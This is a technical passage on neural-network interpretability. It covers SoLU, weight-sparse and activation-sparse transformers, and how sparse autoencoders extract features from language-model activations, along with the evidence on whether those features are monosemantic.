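where the softmax runs over the neurons in a layer. The function leaves inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks inputs of (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter each. A feature that depends on one neuron therefore comes through more strongly than one spread over several.

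On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. The researchers recovered almost all of the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales activations to a standard size. But rescaling can also restore the spread-out activations that SoLU has shrunk, and the researchers came to suspect that it was allowing superposition to return.

To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, evaluators read the text that activated each neuron most strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, which had 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons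 from each model, that increase is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

The evaluation also missed weaker activations. In a note added later, Elhage and colleagues said they had become more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron can respond to one concept when it fires strongly and to others when it fires weakly. An architecture that encourages large activations could therefore look better on this test without having fewer neurons that mix concepts.

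Of the experiments described here, the one-active-neuron runs by Bricken and colleagues are the most directly relevant to the cross-entropy argument, but they are reported in the least detail. Bricken and colleagues say that "in many cases" models reached a lower loss with polysemantic neurons, but they don't give the losses, the number of neurons in each layer or the proportion that were polysemantic.

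Mixed neurons would be no surprise in a layer of 512 neurons, so it would be more informative if the neurons were still badly mixed in a much wider layer.

### Suppressing monosemantic neurons

If mixed neurons help a model predict text, then discouraging monosemantic ones might improve it. Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, tried this while training three models from the Pythia family, with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They scored each activation $z$ by its squared distance from the neuron's average, divided by the neuron's variance:

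$$\frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S^2}.$$

They then added a penalty on the highest-scoring 2% of neurons in two middle layers.

On three question-answering benchmarks, the models' accuracy rose by a relative average of 2.0% when they saw no worked examples and 2.3% when they saw five. Some of the gains were tiny. With no worked examples, the largest model's score on the ARC-Challenge science questions rose from 22.5% to 23.0%, or six more correct answers out of 1,172. In the same setting, dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off units during training, gave the 410-million-parameter model the same average gain as the penalty. Wang and colleagues trained for only a tenth of the usual number of steps.

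A bigger problem is that the score measures how unusual an activation is, not how many concepts the neuron responds to. A neuron that fired strongly but rarely on both Korean text and academic citations would also score highly. Wang and colleagues did find that neurons already identified as monosemantic scored higher than randomly chosen ones, so the score is at least somewhat related to monosemanticity. But they applied the penalty to the output of whole transformer blocks (the residual stream), not to the hidden units of an MLP, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it helps for MLP neurons to mix concepts.

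*Beyond Interpretability*, a paper at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports by contrast that monosemantic features make models more robust, for example to noisy data. The two findings are compatible, since a change could improve accuracy on ordinary questions while making a model more fragile. Neither shows which kind of neuron cross-entropy training favours.

### Sparse weights

Researchers can also restrict a network's connections rather than its activations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI on Python code, using cross-entropy loss. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

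A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues expected this to make the model less likely to spread a concept over many channels or neurons. It may also make a neuron less likely to merge unrelated concepts, because recognising each one is likely to take up some of its few connections. Limiting the number of active neurons doesn't have this effect, because each neuron can still have any number of connections.

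Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it when they held everything else at its average activation. At the same overall loss, the circuits in weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

The circuit for closing strings uses two neurons. One detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, and an attention head carries this second neuron's value to the end of the string. The second neuron represents one concept if we treat "type of quotation mark" as a single concept, but two if we count "single quote" and "double quote" separately.

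Neurons in a small circuit aren't necessarily monosemantic, since they might do something else on text outside the task. When Gao and colleagues checked the neurons and channels in their circuits against the full range of training text, some were exactly monosemantic and others were not. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also had other functions, although much less than in ordinary models. They suggest that a little superposition may be fundamentally useful, or that their models were too narrow.

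Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights by removing them one at a time and recording where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules for when each weight mattered. To pass, a rule had to apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage from removing it, and restoring it everywhere else could undo no more than 25%.

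The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a rule that held reliably on ten new text samples. The two middle rows compare models of the same architecture that Drori trained on simple stories.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, weight-sparse | 15.0% |
| Drori, weight-sparse | 9.6% |
| Drori, ordinary | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 0.4% |

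Weight sparsity clearly helps, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have seemed to lack one only because their effects were too small to measure. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had a reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also studied only when a weight matters, not everything it does.

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because current chips are designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers. They think that better methods could narrow the gap but that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Drori recovered some of the performance lost to sparsity by joining a sparse core to an ordinary output layer.

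Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to study an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model alongside translators that convert activations between the two models. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. If the approach works more widely, researchers could learn from sparse models without replacing ordinary ones.

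### Sparse activations in a wide network

Gao and colleagues limited activations as well as weights, allowing about one in four activations to be nonzero. They found that some activation sparsity helped and too much was harmful. More recent work has also had considerable success with sparse activations alone, so the evidence doesn't show that sparse weights succeed where sparse activations fail.

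In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active can fire on any token. This is far less restrictive than allowing one, because there are about $5 \times 10^{26}$ ways to choose eight neurons from 8,192 and only 8,192 ways to choose one.

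For 100 randomly chosen neurons, a language model wrote a description of the text that activated the neuron most strongly. It then used the description to predict whether each of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Its predictions were 87% accurate on average, compared with 50% for guessing. An ordinary model with the same loss scored 61%, and one with the same number of neurons scored 67%. The extra neurons therefore account for only a small part of the improvement.

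This test is an imperfect measure of whether a neuron responds to a single concept, because a neuron that mixes two could score well with a description such as "Korean text or academic citations". Like the SoLU evaluation, it also favours strong activations. Korznikov and colleagues partly addressed both problems by examining 20 random neurons at several levels of activation. They found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story.

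This approach required far fewer extra resources than sparse weights. The sparse model had eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary model with the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models of different widths and sparsity levels and fitted a formula to their losses. According to the formula, a model with eight active neurons instead of 64 needs only about 2.3 times as many neurons to reach the same loss. Nobody knows whether the formula holds for large models trained on ordinary text.

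Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. About 150 of the original neurons accounted for 80% of what a typical new neuron represented. One new neuron combined body parts, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns. The MLP was trained only on squared error, so squeezing many features into fewer neurons can produce heavily mixed neurons even without cross-entropy.

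### Is the architectural route "non-viable"?

Bricken and colleagues called designing models without polysemantic neurons "non-viable", and said they did not believe architectural changes could produce *fully* monosemantic language models. Nobody has yet built one. Gao and colleagues still find units that mix concepts in small models that write simple code, and the evidence in *Sparse Transformer* comes from a sample of neurons in a model trained on children's stories.

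But the verdict now looks too strong as a reason to give up on the approach. Bricken and colleagues recognised that such models would not have to perform well to be useful for research. The newer models are only partly monosemantic, but their neurons and circuits are much easier to understand than those of ordinary models with the same loss. Anthropic's one-active-neuron runs showed that extreme sparsity is not enough by itself, but they did not settle how well milder sparsity can work in a wide network.

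The success of *Sparse Transformer* is also consistent with the cross-entropy argument. The argument is that neurons will mix concepts when there are too few neurons, and thousands per layer may be nearly enough for simple stories. The argument also concerns models with one active neuron, whereas combinations of eight active neurons can convey far more.

Researchers could use existing models to test whether neurons mix concepts because there are too few of them. Korznikov and colleagues released all 35 of their models, which have between 256 and 16,384 neurons per layer, but reported interpretability scores for only one of the sparse ones. If a shortage of neurons is the cause, then among the models with eight active neurons, the narrow ones should have many more polysemantic neurons than the wide ones. Superposition would produce the same trend, so distinguishing the two explanations would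 also require training models with a single active neuron at several widths.

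## How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

Instead of redesigning a language model, researchers can train a second, simpler network on its activations. Bricken and colleagues ran their one-layer model on 40 million passages of text and recorded the MLP's activation vector at 250 tokens in each, which gave them 10 billion vectors of 512 numbers. They shuffled the vectors and trained sparse autoencoders on about 8 billion of them. An autoencoder is trained only to reproduce each vector, without using the text or the model's predictions.

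### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The autoencoder first subtracts a fixed vector $b_d$ from the activation vector $x$. Training adjusts $b_d$, which starts near the middle of the data. The encoder then applies a matrix $W_e$, adds a bias for each latent and passes the results through a ReLU:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big).$$

Each number $f_i$ is the activation of one latent. The decoder multiplies every latent's activation by that latent's direction $d_i$, which has length 1, and adds up the results:

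$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Training lowers the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the total activation multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse. Penalising L0, the number of active latents, would be more direct, but a tiny change to a weight usually leaves that number the same, so the penalty's gradient would usually be zero and could not guide training. The directions need a fixed length because the autoencoder could otherwise halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the output.

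Each latent has one set of weights for detecting a feature, its encoder direction, and another for writing it back, its decoder direction. Bricken and colleagues allowed the two to differ. In their dictionary, three latents for different kinds of base64 (binary data written as text) had similar decoder directions but less similar encoder directions, which helped to distinguish the three. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found a median angle of 60 degrees between a latent's encoder and decoder directions.

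Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents and studied one with 4,096 most closely.

### Three features in two dimensions

A small example shows what the penalty does. Suppose a two-dimensional layer stores three features along directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

Each feature is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, and its strength is always positive. When only feature 1 is present, with strength 2, the activation vector is (2, 0).

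Take an autoencoder with three latents that uses these directions in both its encoder and decoder, with all biases at zero. The dot products of (2, 0) with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU turns them into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (2, 0) exactly.

Latent activations of (3, 1, 1) or (7, 5, 5) also rebuild (2, 0), because the three directions add up to zero and raising all three latents by the same amount does not change the output. The penalty favours the solution with a single active latent because its activations total 2, compared with 5 and 17 for the other two.

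The penalty also determines which directions the latents take. If we turn the whole dictionary by 60 degrees, every latent points midway between two features. The autoencoder can still rebuild each feature perfectly, so squared error alone does not favour the original dictionary. But (2, 0) now needs two latents with an activation of 2 each, which doubles the penalty. Turning the dictionary by just 10 degrees raises the penalty by 29%. The penalty is lowest when each latent lines up with one feature. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes the general point that without sparsity, a rotated set of directions may reconstruct the data equally well.

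The penalty has a cost, because it makes activations too small. For a single feature of strength $a$, the autoencoder minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, and the best activation is

$$f = a - \lambda/2,$$

or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a strength of 2 becomes 1.8, a strength of 0.5 becomes 0.3, and anything below 0.2 disappears. This effect is known as shrinkage, and weak features lose the largest share of their strength.

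The encoder also makes mistakes when two features are present. If features 1 and 2 both have a strength of 2, the activation vector is (1, 1.73), and the first two latents are 1 each instead of 2. Changing the encoder's weights cannot fix this in general. The first latent would match feature 1's strength regardless of the other two features only if its encoder direction were perpendicular to both $d_2$ and $d_3$, and no direction in the plane is. In this example, only about 1% of the inputs with at least one feature have more than one, so these errors add little to the average loss.

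### Recovering many values from few dimensions

With 4,096 latents and 512 neurons, finding the latents' activations means solving 512 equations for 4,096 unknowns. There are usually infinitely many solutions. Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies when sparsity narrows them down to one. The sparse solution is unique only if no two different sparse sets of activations produce the same vector. The three-feature example meets this condition as long as at most two features are present. If all three are present with a strength of 1, they cancel to zero, and no method could distinguish that input from one with no features.

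The number of dimensions needed depends far more on how many concepts are active at once than on how many exist. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million concepts, of which 100 are active at a time. In theory, the required number of dimensions grows in proportion to $k \ln(N/k)$, where $k$ of the $N$ concepts are active. That expression is about 920 in this example, whereas a purely linear decoder would need about 20,000 dimensions. Many transformers have around 4,096, which is enough by the first estimate but not the second. Both estimates leave out unknown constants, so they are only rough guides. They also apply to a decoder that is given the concepts' directions, whereas a sparse autoencoder has to learn them.

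### Why the encoder is so simple

Finding the sparsest solution exactly is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. Established dictionary-learning methods approximate it, often by refining an answer for one activation vector at a time over many steps. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these methods before choosing the sparse autoencoder, whose encoder computes its answer in one step.

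"Towards Monosemanticity" gives two reasons for using a sparse autoencoder instead of a more powerful method. First, its encoder works in a single step, so it can process billions of vectors. Second, a more powerful method might be "too strong" and find features in the activations that the language model itself cannot access. A sparse autoencoder has much the same structure as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at picking out features.

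*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that a simple encoder of this kind cannot recover sparse features perfectly even in cases where compressed sensing can, as in the example with two features present. But a better encoder may not help much by itself. In experiments on artificial data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the directions a sparse autoencoder had learned and replaced its encoder with a many-step method. The results were still poor because many of the directions were wrong. With the correct directions, the same method recovered the features almost perfectly.

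On activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, the many-step method also beat TopK sparse autoencoders at classifying text on all eight datasets tested. The method could still be too strong, because it may extract information in the activations that the model doesn't use. But layers after the one under study can process a feature further, so a single-step encoder could easily be weaker than the model.

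### Latents that never fire

Some latents stop firing during training, or never start, and researchers call these latents dead. If a latent's input to the ReLU is negative on every vector, its activation is always zero. A small change to its encoder weights then does not change the loss, so training cannot improve it.

Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling them. At four points early in training, they looked for latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, which covered about 100 million vectors. They then measured the autoencoder's loss on a random sample of 819,200 vectors and drew one vector for each dead latent, with probability proportional to the square of its loss. They rescaled that vector and used it as the latent's new decoder direction. They set the latent's encoder vector to the same direction at a fifth of the usual length, so that the latent would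 fire only weakly at first. Resampling worked better than leaving dead latents alone, although each round caused a spike in the loss.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that up to 90% of latents in large dictionaries died without preventive measures. They initialized the encoder directions to match the decoder directions and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the other latents miss. With both changes, only 7% of latents died in a 16-million-latent dictionary trained on GPT-4 activations.

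Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that many dead latents are already dead before training starts. Suppose one number in the activation vector is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A latent whose random starting weight on that number is −0.01 gets a constant contribution of about −10, which the rest of the vector can almost never offset. The same autoencoder had almost no dead latents on the language model GPT-2, but 72% of its latents were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Subtracting the average activation before training cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. Bricken and colleagues' $b_d$, which starts near the middle of the data, has much the same effect.

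### Why no single number shows success

An autoencoder can have low reconstruction error without finding single-concept features. MLP activations are never negative after a ReLU, so an autoencoder with one latent per neuron could copy every vector perfectly, and its latents would be the original polysemantic neurons. Requiring sparsity as well is not enough. Gao and colleagues point out that a dictionary with unlimited latents could give every possible vector its own latent. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent at a time, but we would learn nothing from it about the structure of the activations.

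Another common test is to put the reconstruction back into the language model and measure how much worse its predictions become. The result depends heavily on the comparison. Using the reconstruction from Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder avoided 98.2% of the increase in loss caused by setting the activations in GPT-4 to zero. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

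Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of dictionary quality based on information theory, hoping that the best dictionary would give the shortest total description of the data. The measure did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed, and it sometimes favoured autoencoders with hundreds of active latents. They instead combined reconstruction error, tests on toy models, inspection by hand and a count of how often each latent fired. The count was useful because almost none of the latents that fired on only about one token in ten million were interpretable.

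### TopK, JumpReLU and current practice

Two designs from 2024 avoid shrinkage by dropping the L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues used TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero:

$$f = \text{TopK}\big(W_e(x - b_d)\big).$$

The loss is then just the squared error, and the researcher sets L0 in advance. To check for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues took the latents that were active on each input and recalculated the activations that would reconstruct it best. The activations tended to rise in L1 autoencoders but not in TopK autoencoders, which suggests that the L1 activations had been too small.

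JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, applied to sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, gives each latent a threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose other features interfere with a latent, giving it inputs of up to 0.3 when its own feature is absent. An ordinary ReLU can block these inputs with a bias of −0.3, but that also reduces a true value of 2 to 1.7. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 blocks the interference and leaves the 2 unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues penalise L0 itself. Moving a threshold slightly affects only the inputs very close to it, so they use those inputs to estimate how the move changes the average loss. On the language model Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at the same L0, but the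 two designs' latents were similarly interpretable in human and automated evaluations.

TopK uses the same number of latents on every token, however complex the text. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead limits the total across a batch, so some tokens can use more than $k$ latents and others fewer. After training, latents are kept if their activations exceed a fixed threshold, regardless of the other tokens in the batch.

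By late 2026 the L1 autoencoder served mainly as a baseline, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses JumpReLU, while *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) lists TopK collections for Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. BatchTopK is common in new research. A typical example is *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), which trains 65,536 latents on Qwen3-8B's activations over 500 million tokens, with an average of 80 latents active at a time (an L0 of 80). *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same amount of data and an L0 of 80 or 160. It also includes Matryoshka autoencoders, which train smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. The activations now often come from the residual stream rather than MLP neurons.

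None of these designs shows which L0 is right, and a poor choice can distort the latents. Gao and colleagues found that latents at a higher L0 were harder to describe with simple token patterns, but each had a more concentrated effect on the model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that better reconstruction at a given L0 does not reliably make an autoencoder more useful.

### Does squared error avoid polysemantic latents?

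Bricken and colleagues think mean squared error (MSE) avoids the problem with cross-entropy, and they are right about one incentive. A sparse autoencoder isn't trained to predict tokens, so narrowing down the possible next tokens doesn't lower its loss.

Adapting the four-feature calculation to reconstruction also supports single-concept latents when concepts never occur together. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions, each has strength 1 and frequency $p$, and only one latent is available. If the latent represents A alone, the squared error is 0 on A and 1 on B. If it points halfway between A and B, the error is 1/2 on each. The average error is $p$ either way, ignoring the bias, which matters little when features are rare. The L1 penalty breaks the tie in favour of the single-concept latent, whose activations on A and B total 1, compared with about 1.41 for the mixed latent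 (0.71 on each). Squared error produces a similar tie in the original four-feature example, where cross-entropy favours the mixed neuron.

Squared error can favour mixing when features occur together. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) considered a single latent and two features, where the second appears only alongside the first. Suppose the first appears alone on 30% of inputs and both appear on 10%, each with a strength of 1. A latent that represents only the first feature leaves an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting it 17 degrees towards the second reduces the error to 0.07. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging, and found that raising the L1 penalty did not stop it in this case.

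Hedging happens when there are too few latents, just as the cross-entropy argument depends on having too few neurons. To test for it in real autoencoders, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and measured how far the old latents moved along the new ones' directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging fell sharply as the number of latents grew, but they still detected some at 65,536. Hedging mixes concepts whose occurrences are related, unlike a neuron that covers both Korean text and academic citations. Even so, it means that MSE does not guarantee single-concept latents.

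When an autoencoder has many latents, the sparsity penalty can favour a latent for a combination of concepts, as in the example of French legal text. If two perpendicular features are both present with a strength of 1, separate latents have a total activation of 2, while a single latent for the combination rebuilds the same vector with an activation of 1.41. Under TopK, the combined latent also uses up only one of the allowed active latents instead of two. When one concept implies another, the same pressure can lead to absorption, where a latent for the general concept does not fire because a more specific one has taken its place.

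Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics and mathematics. They acknowledged that their L1 penalty might be partly responsible, but suspected that the language model uses some of these combinations. Separate features for "the" and for physics could only add their effects on the next-token scores, whereas a combined feature could specifically raise the scores of nouns that follow "the" in physics. The autoencoder's loss cannot distinguish these explanations, because combined latents can lower it in either case.

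## Whether extracted features respond to a single concept

An autoencoder's training loss does not show whether its latents respond to single concepts, so researchers have to examine what makes each latent fire and how it affects the model's output. Bricken and colleagues started with latents for Arabic script, DNA sequences, base64 and Hebrew. They acknowledged that they had cherry-picked these four because a program can recognise Arabic letters, for example, much more easily than writing about fantasy games.

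### The Arabic-script latent

The latent A/1/3450 fires on text in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which share a script. To test it, Bricken and colleagues scored each token by how much more likely its characters were in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}.$$

This allowed them to check both whether the text is in Arabic script when the latent fires (specificity) and whether the latent fires when the text is in Arabic script (sensitivity). Specificity is the more important test of monosemanticity, because a polysemantic unit would also fire on something unrelated.

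Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, about 620 times its overall share. It makes up 25% of tokens when the latent is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5. Weak activations affect the model's predictions less, so their lower specificity matters less, but a second concept would also be easiest to miss among them. Bricken and colleagues suggest that weak activations may instead be inconsistent because the latent's direction is at a slight angle to the ideal one, which makes it respond a little to other things.

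The latent is less sensitive than it is specific. In one sample of text, it failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but a second Arabic-script latent fired in those five places. When the tokenizer splits a character into two tokens, A/1/3450 usually fires only on the second token, and a third latent fires on the first. The dictionary therefore has several latents for Arabic script, even though each may respond to nothing else.

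Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activation and the script score was 0.74. It was 0.8 for DNA, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. A low correlation can result from errors in the score rather than in the latent. For instance, the program scores hexadecimal strings as base64, but the dictionary has a separate latent for them. In all but two of the sampled cases where the DNA latent and the DNA score disagreed, the latent was active on DNA that the program had missed, often because of a space or a punctuation mark.

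These results are consistent with either a latent for one script or a latent for three or more languages. As with the neuron that fires on both senses of "bank", the number of concepts depends on what we treat as one concept. The latent is still very different from a neuron that fires on both Korean text and HTTP requests.

Bricken and colleagues also tested how the latent affects the model's output. This check is largely independent because the autoencoder sees only the activations during training, not how the model uses them. They multiplied the latent's direction by the weights that lead to the logits. Most tokens received a weight near zero, but a separate group with high weights consisted of Arabic characters and parts of them.

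They then removed the latent's contribution from whole passages and ran the rest of the model as usual. This made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens and improved only its predictions of punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, a sequence it would normally continue, and held the latent at its highest observed activation. The model then generated text that matched their interpretation of the latent.

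These interventions show that the model uses the direction roughly as its description suggests, but not that it is exactly the right direction, since a slightly different one would have similar effects. The test is also easier in a one-layer model, where a latent affects the logits almost directly.

No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script as the latent does. The latent's direction has weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are all negative. The neuron whose activations match the latent's most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic makes up only a small fraction of the text that activates it. When Bricken and colleagues looked at the 20 strongest examples for every neuron, they found Arabic in only one example, for one neuron. Eighteen of that neuron's other examples were in English. Someone who studied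 the neurons one at a time would probably never have discovered that the model had anything specific to Arabic script.

### Ratings of typical latents

Four hand-picked latents cannot be assumed to represent the other 4,092, so Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. His ratings reflected how confident he was in an explanation, how well it fitted the activations and the effects on the logits, and how specific it was. The SoLU evaluators had looked only at strong activations, so he scored separate ranges of activation from weak to strong, for a total of 412 ranges from 162 latents and neurons.

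The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The difference is large enough to be convincing even with only one rater. But the sample left out the 460 latents (11% of the dictionary) that never fired or fired on fewer than one token in a million. As with Arabic, stronger activations fitted the explanations better than weaker ones.

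Automated ratings covered far more latents. Anthropic's language model Claude read examples of text that activated a latent, wrote a description, and used it to predict the latent's activations on new text. Its predictions were better for latents than for neurons. Claude also used the descriptions to judge whether a latent or neuron made a given token more likely, and was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a much smaller gap between latents and the MLP's own units.

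A latent can pass this kind of test without being monosemantic. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a latent that fires on Socrates and on Los Angeles, both of which are rare. A random sample of test passages would probably mention neither. The description "Socrates" would then correctly predict that the latent does not fire on any of the passages, and the test would not show that it also fires on Los Angeles.

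Zhang and Wang designed a test that always includes strong activations. They give a language model a latent's description and three passages, one each from the latent's low, medium and high activations, and have it rank the passages by activation. Guessing would give the correct order one time in six. They checked the test on 80 artificial latents, giving each a correct description and one that swapped its high and medium activations. The correct description scored higher on the new test for all 80 latents, but for at most 22 on tests that check only whether a latent fires.

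They then applied the test to more than 28,000 latents from over 600 autoencoders, and divided the latents in each dictionary into quarters by their average share of the total activation. The language model ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the top quarter and 64.1% for the rest. For BatchTopK autoencoders, the score was 61.5% for the top quarter and 69.9% for the bottom quarter, but for JumpReLU autoencoders there was no significant difference. The latents that contribute most are therefore somewhat harder to describe than typical ones, and an average over all latents can hide this.

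The accuracy of a ranking does not prove whether a latent responds to one concept or mixes several. The ranking can be wrong because the description identifies the right concept without explaining what makes the latent fire strongly, and it can be correct even when the description names two concepts.

Zhang and Wang also found latents that respond to different contexts but have similar effects. In an autoencoder trained on a small Pythia model, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They rarely fire together, but their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74 (identical directions would score 1). Adding either direction to the model's activations in contexts where neither latent was active had very similar effects on the output. Judged only by what activates it, each latent might count as monosemantic, but the model may use the two directions in nearly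 the same way.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to models with several layers and found interpretable latents, independently of Bricken and colleagues' work that year. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. The method therefore works far beyond a single layer of 512 neurons, at least in the sense that it produces latents people can describe.

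### How much of the model the latents account for

Even if every latent responded to one concept, the dictionary might leave out much of what the model does. To measure this, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This raised the model's loss 21% as much as setting the activations to zero did, so the reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP's reduction in loss. A dictionary of 131,072 latents preserved 94.5%.

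These percentages can make the remaining error seem less important than it is, as Gao and colleagues' results for GPT-4 showed. Bricken and colleagues expect a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would require more latents than the last.

This measure also cannot show that the latents are monosemantic, since the original neurons would score 100%. The reconstruction uses each latent's exact activations, including weak ones that don't fit its description, so a score of 79% does not mean that people understand 79% of the layer.

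Bricken and colleagues proposed a stricter test that replaces the latents' activations with those a language model predicts from the latents' descriptions. If the model being studied still worked well, the descriptions would have captured most of what matters. Bricken and colleagues estimated that testing 100,000 latents on a single 4,096-token passage would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices.

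### Networks with random weights

Text is full of patterns, so an autoencoder might find interpretable latents even in a network that has learned nothing. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each of their model's weight matrices and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not interpret them. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure than the text alone could explain.

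Larger models gave a less reassuring result. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to predict which highlighted tokens activated each latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' findings.

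As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector for each token every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The test can therefore detect a complete absence of structure, but it often fails to distinguish what a network has learned from what was already in its input.

A random network can preserve that structure because it still treats the same token in the same way each time. Suppose the input to a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse list of which properties are present and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

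$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions have changed, but the properties are the same and just as sparse, so an autoencoder could find a latent for the word "file" in either set of activations. Heap and colleagues also found that passing data through a small random network could make the data easier to reconstruct sparsely.

Many latents in random networks probably respond to one thing, but they differ from latents in trained networks in what they respond to. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread across different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if the latents were becoming more abstract, whereas most latents in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

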